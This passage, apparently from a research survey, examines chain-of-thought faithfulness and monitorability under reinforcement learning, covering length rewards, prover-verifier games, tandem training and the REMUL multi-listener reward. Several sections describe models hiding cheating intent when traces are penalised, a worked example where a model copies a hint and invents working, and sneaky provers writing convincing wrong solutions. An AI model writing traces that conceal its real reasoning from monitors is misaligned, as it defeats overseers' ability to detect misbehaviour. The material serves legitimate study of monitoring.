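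In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, with a reward for right answers and a small one for format. As training went on, accuracy on counting and spatial questions rose, while the share of responses whose final answer agreed with the reasoning trace generally fell. Agreement is a weaker property than faithfulness, since a trace can agree with an answer it did nothing to produce, but a trace that argues for one answer and is followed by another is clearly faulty. The results varied a lot between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets.

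Other runs with the same kind of reward made traces more informative. Chen and colleagues found that the rate at which a Claude model disclosed hints rose early in reinforcement learning, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. The rate then levelled off, never exceeding 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied this early rise by training two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different kinds of data, rewarding only accuracy and format. Their main score is the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. The table shows the average change on science, code and general questions.

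| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The table probably exaggerates the slowdown. The first column uses the best score from the first 300 steps, and the second measures the later gain from that score. If scores are noisy, picking the best one inflates the early gain and shrinks the later gain. The averages also don't show that training the larger model only on science made its traces harder to monitor on code questions and on a test for deliberate underperformance.

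These results contradict any claim that answer-only training always harms the trace, but they are weaker evidence on whether the answer depends on the trace. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers relied more on the traces, and models with higher scores often paid less attention to the trace when answering. A model that attends more to the prompt may mention a hint more often without using its trace any more than before. Mentioning the hint helps a monitor, but it is only part of faithfulness.

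Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, claim that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers depend on its reasoning trace. They tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and counting how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the answer changed after 87.5% of deletions for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91.3% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the best predictor in their sample of how much answers depend on individual steps.

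The comparison can't support that conclusion because it is between different models, not between stages of one model's training. DeepSeek made R1-32B by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's outputs, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. xAI had not disclosed its methods for Grok-4, so Basu and Chakraborty class that model's reasoning mode as lacking such training because of how it behaves, which assumes what they are trying to show.

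### Writing out every step

Training for faithfulness can reduce accuracy if it forces the model to work in a way that suits it badly. A transformer does a great deal of computation before it writes each token, which is enough to answer some questions without written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving five vision-language models an empty thought, so that they answered without reasoning in text. Across five datasets, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one, with changes from −2.3 to +6.2 points. ViGoRL-Spatial, a model trained to tie its reasoning to locations in the image, did better without written reasoning on all five datasets.

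Suppose a developer requires such a model to reach every answer through steps that a reader can follow. The model can then no longer use a method that works about as well, and errors in the written steps can spoil the answer. If a solution needs ten intermediate results, each correct 98% of the time, and any error makes the answer wrong, the model will be right about $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$ of the time. A model that could recognise the answer directly in 90% of cases would lose eight percentage points of accuracy. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices one, which is too pessimistic for models that check their work.

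A small prompting experiment by Basu and Chakraborty is consistent with this. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 100 film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. When they told it to go through the indicators of sentiment one by one, the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. However, the prompt asked for a different analysis as well as a more explicit one, and a list of positive and negative phrases can miss the point of a review. Another prompt, which told the model to explain why each step was necessary, barely changed how much its answers depended on the steps.

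The older evidence that more faithful reasoning can lower accuracy also comes from prompting. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a model split a question into simpler ones. In the strictest version, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. Its final answers depended more on the written reasoning than they did with an ordinary trace, but they were less accurate. When the model answered all the sub-questions in one context, both faithfulness and accuracy were in between. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the separation itself, because a sub-question can be ambiguous without the original question. The model was not trained for faithfulness here, and it predates today's reasoning models.

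In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) built a classifier out of a language model and forced it to base its decisions on features that people had defined. Its classification performance dropped by 7.34%, but people who worked with it were faster and more appropriately confident than people with no AI assistance. The result supports the general idea that limiting a model to concepts people can inspect may reduce its accuracy. The experiment did not involve training a model to write faithful reasoning traces, so it doesn't measure how that training affects accuracy.

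DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward for keeping to one language, based on the proportion of words in the target language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read. Prover–verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, showed a similar loss. Keeping to one language doesn't make a reasoning trace any more faithful, so DeepSeek's result shows only that constraints on how a model writes can reduce its performance.

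There is much less reason to expect a trade-off when the model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 96% of GSM8K problems with written reasoning and 2% when told to answer directly. The direct score is suspiciously low for such a strong model, but it stayed near zero when they reworded the instruction in several ways. Requiring this model to write out its steps on maths problems does not lower its accuracy, though it could if the steps must also be in a form the model would not otherwise use.

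### Two rewards on the same text

A developer who wants both aims may simply add a reward for the trace to the reward for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}(a) + R_{\text{trace}}(c).$$

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, propose a way to predict before training whether this will make the trace less monitorable. The two rewards are in conflict if earning the first requires the model to write something that lowers the second. They are aligned if writing what earns the second also helps earn the first, and orthogonal if neither affects the other. In their training runs, conflicting rewards made traces less monitorable and were also hard to optimise.

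The earlier arithmetic task, in which a professor's guess is usually right, shows how the conflict works under GRPO. Suppose the developer wants to stop the model from copying the guess, and has a judge read each trace and take off half a point if it admits to copying.

| Response | Answer reward | Trace penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the guess and admits it | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
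| Copies the guess and invents the working | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Works it out and gets it wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Works it out and gets it wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

Training now most strongly reinforces the response with invented working. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it punishes the model for admitting that it copied, and the model can stop admitting it and still copy. If the judge takes off 2 points, the open copier's advantage falls to −1.41, while the secret copier's is still the highest in the group, at +1.41.

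In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning traces that revealed an intention to cheat. The models learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

Yan and Hewitt devised a training method in which a trace that names what the reward favours also helps the model produce a high-scoring output. After a first training run with the flawed reward, they showed another language model some outputs and their scores and had it write several descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score when added to its prompt. Then they trained again from the start, with the description in half of the prompts. They left the description out when updating the model, so that it learned to state the objective unprompted.

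The monitor then flagged 85% of the misbehaviour instead of 18%. The models still misbehaved in 79% of outputs, so the method mostly made the misbehaviour easier to detect. It also caused false alarms. Some models trained on the correct reward also learned to state their objective, and the monitor often wrongly flagged this as misbehaviour on the task of scoring two responses.

Rewards for short traces are harder to classify, since they don't target any particular content. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that such rewards would make traces less monitorable, and found this in toy tasks. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three more realistic methods on three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using competition maths problems for training. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds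 a fixed limit. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises responses that are longer or shorter. GLP compares correct responses to the same problem and gives the shortest a bonus and the longest a penalty.

The researchers tested the traces by giving the models a user's political views, or telling them which diagnosis most doctors favoured, and checking whether a monitor could tell when this had changed the answer. In the test with political views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its traces were up to 70% shorter. Mentioning that the user leans left takes only one sentence, so a shorter trace still had room for it.

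The medical cues became harder to spot only after heavy compression. With L1's smallest target, 512 tokens, scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Among responses in which Qwen3-8B followed the cue, the monitor wrongly judged that 40% had ignored it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B tended to mention the cue but present it as agreeing with its own conclusion, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

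Lack of space can't fully explain this. Olmo3-7B with the smallest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The loss was greater the more training had shortened a model's traces from their original length. Perhaps a model that has to cut most of its usual reasoning keeps the argument for its answer and drops the account of how it got there. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but if it is right, the two rewards would conflict only when the pressure to shorten traces is strong.

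Rewarding accuracy and faithful reasoning together can still teach a model a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues gave credit only when the answer was correct and the trace agreed with it, which preserved agreement. They then combined this reward with training examples that included true or false captions, or the start of a correct or incorrect line of reasoning, to teach the model when to trust such text. The model instead learned to follow the helpful captions and openings, because copying a correct line of reasoning produces both the right answer and a matching trace.

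### How much of the cost comes from the measure

Some measures of faithfulness go down when a model gets better at its task. The earlier examples were curves scored against the answer key and tests that insert a mistake. Han and colleagues insert a whole flawed argument, and their definition heavily penalizes a model for recovering from it.

Suppose the model normally gives the right answer, A, and the inserted argument wrongly concludes B. If the model derives A afresh and answers A without commenting on the flawed argument, it counts as unfaithful, because its text moves from B to A without explaining why. If it identifies the flaw and then answers A, its text is coherent, but it still fails under the definition as written, because the insertion has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. A model passes if it accepts the flawed argument and answers B.

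Reinforcement learning for correct answers teaches models to recover from bad reasoning, so it could lower this score without making their normal traces less faithful. Two results suggest this. Most failures occurred after the insertion, and incoherent text was comparatively rare without it. Models also scored lowest on code and maths, at 24% and 28%, compared with an average of 70% on legal questions. In code and maths, a model usually has to correct a wrong step before it can reach a correct answer.

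If recovery were the full explanation, more accurate models should look less faithful. Han and colleagues found almost no relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks (correlation 0.09, confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). That counts against the strongest version of the objection, but recovery may still explain the drops within MiMo and Olmo, because a comparison across many models and tasks can miss an effect of one stage of training. Counting how many of the new failures end in the model's original answer would come closer to settling the question.

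Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a measure with a different weakness. They show a predictor model a question and the tested model's answer, then ask it to predict the answer to a similar question, such as one about a patient with slightly different test results. If the predictor is right with probability $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

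Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. For Olmo3-7B with L1, it fell from 38.4% to about 21%.

The tested model's consistency limits how well any predictor can do. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time and $a_{\text{no}}$ is 60%, the highest possible NSG is $(0.90 - 0.60)/0.40 = 75\%$. An 8-point drop in consistency, to 82%, lowers that maximum by 20 points, to 55%, even if the traces stay the same. In most of the settings where NSG got worse, the lower maximum accounted for more than half of the loss. Changes in NSG had a rank correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency, compared with 0.46 with changes in length.

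This part of the loss is real. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for about 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1's middle target, it predicted diabetes in about half of the samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so a doctor who relied on them would expect much more consistent answers than the model gives. But the remedy is to make the answers more consistent, which a reward for fuller traces might not do.

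When the change to the question altered the model's answer, the traces did become more misleading in 10 of the 15 settings, lowering the predictors' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points. But shorter traces don't have to be worse. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its overall NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Deleting single steps can also be a misleading test of faithfulness. Kimi-K2.5 solved only 2% of GSM8K problems without written reasoning, yet deleting any one sentence of its reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that the model needs some reasoning but that the particular steps are interchangeable. But when they gave the model just one sentence of its reasoning, it reached its original answer 90.9% of the time. Since it could rarely solve the problems by answering directly, it probably did fresh reasoning during the test. If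 so, the deletions are weak evidence of whether it had used the original steps, and training that made a model better at filling gaps would look like a loss of faithfulness.

### When the trade-off appears

Accuracy training is most likely to make the trace less faithful when the model can earn the reward without writing anything relevant. A developer can check for this before training by suppressing the trace, as Zhao and colleagues did. If accuracy hardly changes, the trace can drift away from the model's actual reasoning without lowering the reward.

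Bürger and colleagues found that needing the trace offers some protection but no guarantee. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder questions, the opposite of what one would expect if difficulty alone forced models to disclose their reasons. Training on very hard problems also brought almost no gain, whereas training on problems of medium difficulty did bring one.

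The relationship between the two aims also varies by model and task. Across checkpoints of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, better maths performance went with more monitorable maths traces. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the relationship was negative in maths and positive in code. Changing the training data improved monitorability in both models without directly rewarding the trace. Xiong and colleagues first trained on everything except instruction following, then added 600 steps of instruction-following data. The best monitorability score was 0.639 for the larger model and 0.566 for the smaller, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for models trained without the added data. Those comparison models also had fewer training steps in total, 800 instead of 1,200, but the gains from other data had mostly slowed by then.

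Faithfulness training should reduce accuracy most on questions that the model answers well without reasoning in text. On problems that it has to solve in writing, the loss depends on what else the reward requires of the text, such as using a particular language, staying within a tight length limit or leaving out something the model relies on. If this account is right, REMUL's requirement that other models be able to continue the trace should reduce accuracy only slightly on long derivations and more on questions that the speaker can answer without written reasoning.

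## Soft execution: having another model finish the reasoning

### Running the reasoning as a program

One way to make the answer depend on the reasoning trace is to write the reasoning as a program and use the program's output as the answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues call this hard execution. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), for example, Lyu and colleagues have a model write a program, which an interpreter runs to compute the answer.

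*Logic-LM* (2023) does the same for logic problems. A language model translates the problem into a symbolic language, a solver computes the answer with fixed rules, and a language model or a set of rules translates the answer into ordinary language.

*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) includes an example about invented creatures. The premises include "Every dumpus is not red" and "Stella is a dumpus", and the question is whether Stella is not red. The relevant part of the translation is, in slightly simplified notation:

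$$\text{dumpus}(\text{Stella}, \text{True}), \qquad \text{dumpus}(x, \text{True}) \Rightarrow \text{red}(x, \text{False}).$$

The solver applies the rule to Stella and derives $\text{red}(\text{Stella}, \text{False})$, so the answer is yes.

This guarantees that the program produced the answer. The solver never receives the original prompt, so a hint there can affect the answer only through the program, and anyone can rerun the program to check the result. *Logic-LM* claims that the reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. If the translation is wrong, the program is still a true record of how the solver got the answer, but it describes a different problem from the one the user asked about.

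With hard execution, the program shows how the model translated the problem but not why. "Every dumpus is not red" can mean that no dumpus is red, or only that not all of them are. The translation takes the first reading. Under the second, the premises don't determine Stella's colour. A professor's guess could also sway a model into writing a program that outputs that guess. The program would fully determine the answer without revealing the professor's influence.

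Many tasks also lack rules that a program could apply. In the murder mysteries that Sivakumaran and colleagues use for evaluation, the task is to name the most likely murderer, which requires judging how strong each suspect's motive is. A program could call a language model to make that judgment and then compare the scores, but the judgment would be as hard to explain as before. Sivakumaran and colleagues accept that hard execution ensures faithfulness but say that it can make a model less flexible.

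### Replacing the interpreter with a model

Soft execution leaves the reasoning in ordinary language and has another language model continue it. Let $x$ be the question and $t = \langle t_1, \dots, t_n \rangle$ the speaker's trace, which leads to its answer $a$. A listener $M$ receives the question and the first $m$ steps, writes the rest of the reasoning itself and gives an answer $a'$:

$$M(x, t_{1:m}) = a', \qquad m \leq n.$$

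The listener doesn't receive the speaker's remaining steps or its answer. The execution succeeds if the listener's answer $a'$ matches the speaker's answer $a$, whether or not that answer is correct.

In a short puzzle, Ana, Ben and Cleo live in three houses in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ben lives immediately to the right of Cleo, and Ana does not live in house 1. Who lives in house 2?

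Suppose the speaker's trace begins, "Ben and Cleo are neighbours, so they have houses 1 and 2 or houses 2 and 3. Ana isn't in house 1, so she must be in house 3." The trace is cut off here, and two listeners continue it.

- The first listener goes back to the question, sees that Ben is to the right of Cleo, and puts Cleo in house 1 and Ben in house 2. It answers Ben.
- The second listener works from the trace, which says only that the two are neighbours. It puts Ben in house 1 and Cleo in house 2, and answers Cleo.

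If the speaker answered Ben, only the first listener matches. The second listener would probably have matched too if the speaker had written that Cleo is immediately to the left of Ben, so rewarding matches encourages the speaker to write down facts that the rest of the argument needs. But if the speaker had wrongly answered Cleo, only the second listener would have matched.

The first listener got the right answer by filling a gap in the trace. An interpreter can't do this, because it runs the program as written. A listener that is good at puzzles might have answered "Ben" without seeing the trace. Because the listener can do its own reasoning, soft execution differs from the early-answering test, in which the original model has to answer without further reasoning. Suppose a listener matches the speaker on 70% of questions when it sees only the question, and on 85% when it also sees half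 the trace. The trace raised the match rate by 15 percentage points, so the 85% alone would greatly overstate how much it helped.

### From recoverability to faithfulness

REMUL rests on the hypothesis that reasoning which other models can follow will be more faithful. Sivakumaran and colleagues don't set out the argument in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. A faithful trace contains the reasoning that determined the answer, so the answer follows from the trace.
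2. If the answer follows from a trace, a capable reader can recover the answer from it.
3. Recoverability can therefore stand in for faithfulness, and rewarding it should make traces more faithful.

The claim that a faithful trace determines the answer has exceptions. A faithful trace may show only that the model picked an option at random, so listeners can't tell which one. The claim is also less plausible for part of a trace than for a whole one. If the speaker switches answers near the end, the first half of the trace may lead listeners to the wrong answer even though the full trace is faithful.

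The larger problem is the inference to recoverability as a stand-in. If faithful traces are recoverable, then a trace that capable readers can't follow to its answer is probably unfaithful. It doesn't follow that a trace they can follow is faithful. Suppose that half of a model's traces are faithful, and that listeners recover the answer from 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the others. Among the traces from which they recover the answer, the faithful share is

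$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%.$$

So recoverability is some evidence of faithfulness before training. But a model can get more reward by making its unfaithful traces easier to follow. If listeners start recovering the answer from 90% of the unfaithful traces too, the faithful share of recovered traces falls back to 50%, and recoverability is no longer evidence of faithfulness.

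In the arithmetic task with the professor's guess, a speaker that copies a correct guess can still write out a clear multiplication that it did not use to get its answer. A listener given half of the multiplication will finish it and get the same number, so the speaker earns full credit.

Soft execution does give this speaker some incentive to do the multiplication, because the professor is wrong a quarter of the time. To justify a wrong guess, the speaker has to put an error in its working. If the error comes after the cut, listeners that multiply correctly will get a different number. The speaker would then match them only about 75% of the time, and could do better by multiplying if its arithmetic is reliable. But the listeners also receive the prompt, which includes the professor's guess. If they tend to copy it too, they will agree with the speaker even when the guess is wrong. A developer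 could remove the guess from the listeners' prompt, but this only works for influences the developer already knows about.

Some faithful traces are also too terse or too advanced for others to follow. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a strong model proving that the first $n$ natural numbers add up to $n(n+1)/2$. The model starts by defining the generating function $A(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} kx^k$, which is sensible for someone who knows the technique. This may be how the model works the problem out, but a weaker listener might be unable to continue.

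West and colleagues would prefer a proof by induction, starting from $n = 1$. A reward for recoverability would also push the speaker toward induction. If the speaker actually switches to induction, its trace can remain faithful. But it might keep solving the problem the old way and write the induction only for the listeners, which would make its trace easier to follow but less faithful than before.

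### Defining faithfulness by the listener

Sivakumaran and colleagues respond to such cases by arguing that faithfulness is a "multi-party property" that depends on both the speaker and the listener. They define an explanation as faithful if it enables the listener to reach the speaker's conclusion without seeing the speaker's answer. They also say the listener should be about as capable as the speaker.

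Under this definition, the multiplication written above a copied guess is faithful if listeners get the same number. The generating-function proof is faithful only to listeners that can apply the technique. The two cases are no longer counterexamples, but only because the definition of "faithful" has changed.

The new definition is practical because a developer can measure faithfulness without knowing what happened inside the speaker. But it loses the link to the speaker's own computation. Replacing the listener can make a faithful trace unfaithful even though the speaker hasn't changed. And if three other models reach the same diagnosis from half of a trace, a doctor learns something about how clear the argument is, but not whether the patient's sex influenced the speaker's diagnosis.

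I don't think REMUL needs this definition. Sivakumaran and colleagues are concerned that traces fail to reflect a model's true computation, and they evaluate REMUL with hint attribution and the AOC tests, which don't involve listeners. It makes more sense to treat recoverability as a training signal and then check whether it improves faithfulness in the ordinary sense.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful reasoning as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour on other inputs. They point out that a model that shifts its answers to please the user can look coherent in each conversation, and that the problem appears only when someone compares several. Comparing the speaker's answers across prompts would also expose the copied guess, because the answer would change with the professor's guess even though the trace attributed it to multiplication.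 Soft execution could miss this because it gives several readers the same prompt and trace. Varying the prompts comes closer to testing what a user wants to know, but someone still has to choose variations that reveal the influence.

### Prover–verifier games

Other researchers had already used a second model as a reader in training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, could check. The solutions were to grade-school maths problems. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

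The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect solutions, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, with its prompt assigning it one of two roles. It earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier in the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that do so in the sneaky role. One early sneaky solution, for example, states that 5 times 9 is 36. The next round's verifier also trains on the prover's solutions, so the old tricks no longer convince it.

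Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. The reward that worked best for legibility was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions. A correct one with $V' = 0.6$ earns $+0.6$, and an incorrect one with $V' = 0.5$ earns $-0.5$. A correct one with $V' = -1.1$ earns $-1$, the lowest reward of the three. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because a reward that put correctness first led to worse training. This choice may explain some of the accuracy the method loses.

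For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also describes a prover trained only for correct answers. Its solutions got longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

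After the game, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those it wrote before training. But the prover achieved only half of the accuracy gain that came from training for correctness alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give final accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training, which would imply a starting accuracy of about 40%. The human results exclude the roughly one-third of problems in each round on which the prover's samples were all correct or all incorrect, so they provide little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

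When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak, illegible provers. A verifier as large as the prover gave high accuracy but poor legibility, and it didn't become harder to fool. REMUL's listeners are about as large as its speaker, so it could have similar problems. But the result may not carry over, because REMUL's listeners continue the reasoning instead of grading it, and Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

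Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can verify the answer without considering how the prover reasoned. They don't claim that the game makes reasoning faithful. The difference between legibility and faithfulness is clear in the sneaky role, which trains the prover to write persuasive working for wrong answers.

They also suspected that some of the lost accuracy came from using one text as both the model's scratchpad and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two by training a solver only for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. In their version of the ordinary game, the prover answered only 22.3% correctly, but it did no separate reasoning before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee concede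 may have lowered its score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, as 99.8% did on a test set. This is far weaker than the usual meaning, because the solver has already reached its answer when the translator starts writing, and the translation may support that answer with an argument the solver never used. The method therefore avoids the loss of accuracy by no longer requiring the explanation to show how the solver worked. A developer could still keep the solver's original trace for monitoring. Kirchner and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage of separating the solver from the translator, because they worried that training pressure on the trace itself might teach a model to hide its intentions.

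### Listeners that judge confidence

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a simulated listener to improve calibration, which is how well a model's expressed confidence matches its chance of being right. A speaker model answers a question, and the listener decides whether to accept the answer based on how confident it sounds. Training takes account of both the listener's decision and whether the answer is right, so it discourages the speaker from sounding sure of wrong answers. Stengel-Eskin and Bansal later worked on REMUL too.

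LACIE trained three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models became better calibrated, as judged by the simulated listener, and more often declined to answer. They also became much more truthful on TruthfulQA, a separate test. LACIE shows that a listener can teach a speaker to communicate how likely it is to be right. But the listener judges a finished response, so LACIE doesn't test whether the reasoning leads to the answer.

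### Taking turns with a weaker model

West and colleagues' tandem training is closer to soft execution. A strong "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model write a solution together, with a coin toss deciding which model writes each word. Only the senior is trained. If the final answer is correct, the update makes the joint solution more likely. Training therefore favors senior text that the junior can continue without ruining the solution. West and colleagues call this handoff robustness and use it as their definition of intelligibility, which is a more modest claim than faithfulness.

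Tandem training was tested on GSM8K with two versions of Llama-2-7b. The senior had been fine-tuned on GSM8K and answered 39% of the test questions correctly, compared with 24% for the junior. The senior had also learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation the junior did not use. Tandem training reduced the share of answers with this notation from 99% to 0% within 20 updates. By then, the senior's accuracy when working alone was 33%, and it later settled at around 30%.

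Much of this loss seems to come from West and colleagues' simple reinforcement learning method, which discarded failed solutions, so the senior learned mostly from easier problems. When the senior trained by the same method without the junior, its accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%, while 99% of its answers kept the notation. They then changed the method to penalise failed solutions and give less weight to the junior's words. Accuracy stayed around 40%, and the notation still disappeared.

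It is less clear that the senior learned what the junior could follow. In the main experiments, the update also made the junior's own words more likely, so the senior may have dropped the notation by imitating the junior's style. Training the senior alone doesn't rule out imitation, because the solutions in that run contained none of the junior's words. The improved method reduced the weight on the junior's words only to 0.2. Training only on the senior's words would be a better test.

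Other runs show how much intelligibility depends on the reader. West and colleagues gave the senior its questions in English but paired it with juniors prompted in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior switched to the junior's language within 50 updates, or 80 for Bulgarian. The switch made its solutions easier for the junior to continue, but a user who asked in English would find a Bulgarian solution harder to read.

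These methods differ from REMUL in what the second model does and in what training rewards.

| Method | What the second model does | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier game | Scores a complete solution | Correct solutions that convince the verifier |
| LACIE | Accepts or rejects a complete response | Confidence that fits whether the answer is right |
| Tandem training | Writes about half the words of the solution | Correct answers to jointly written solutions |
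| REMUL | Finishes a partial trace | Listener answers that match the speaker's |

The other three methods all use the correct answer to decide what to reinforce. REMUL's matching reward doesn't, so it could be used on questions with no answer key. But the speaker gets the same reward for leading every listener to its own answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so accuracy has to come from a separate part of the training.

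## Building the multi-listener reward

REMUL's first stage trains the speaker with the matching reward alone. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two speakers this way, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (a Microsoft model of about the same size), on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which is older and easier than BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The questions come from five tasks on which written reasoning reliably helps: ordering five objects from clues, checking whether a set of directions leads back to the start, finding when someone was free, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and tracking objects that people swap.

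### Scoring one trace

The training program does the following for each question:

1. The speaker writes five outputs, each with its own trace and answer.
2. The program splits each trace at its line breaks and makes three partial traces, from the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines.
3. Three listeners (Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B) each receive the question and one partial trace at a time, continue the reasoning and answer.
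4. The program counts how many of the nine listener answers equal the speaker's answer.
5. GRPO converts the five counts into advantages and updates all of the speaker's weights.

The count is the matching reward,

$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\left[a_j^i = a\right],$$

where $a$ is the speaker's answer, $a_j^i$ is listener $i$'s answer from partial trace $j$, and the bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ. The reward therefore runs from 0 to 9.

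For example, Dana has a red book, Eli a blue one and Fay a green one. Dana and Eli swap books, then Eli and Fay, then Dana and Fay. Which book does Dana have now? Suppose the speaker answers "red" after this trace:

1. Dana has red, Eli has blue, Fay has green.
2. I'll take the swaps in order.
3. After Dana and Eli swap, Dana has blue and Eli has red.
4. After Eli and Fay swap, Eli has green and Fay has red.
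5. After Dana and Fay swap, Dana has red and Fay has blue.
6. So Dana has the red book.
7. Dana's book went from red to blue to red, which fits.
8. The answer is red.

The partial traces end after lines 2, 4 and 6. The listeners might answer as follows.

| Listener | From 2 lines | From 4 lines | From 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | red | red | red |
| Phi-4 | blue | red | red |
| Qwen3 | green | red | red |

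Seven of the nine answers match, so the reward is 7. Suppose the other four outputs for this question earn 9, 8, 8 and 3. The mean of all five rewards is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.10, so their advantages are $+0.95$, $+0.48$, $+0.48$ and $-1.91$. The trace above gets an advantage of zero because its reward equals the mean. If all five outputs had earned 9, none would have produced a training signal. That may happen often on BBH, since three 14-billion-parameter reasoning models can probably answer many of its questions unaided.

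The listeners never receive the last quarter of the speaker's trace or its final answer, but the update also changes how the speaker writes both. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the trace easier to continue, or by changing the speaker's answer to one that listeners are more likely to give.

Sivakumaran and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 64 |
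| Passes over the training set (epochs) | 3 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ |
| Strength of the KL penalty | 0.001 |
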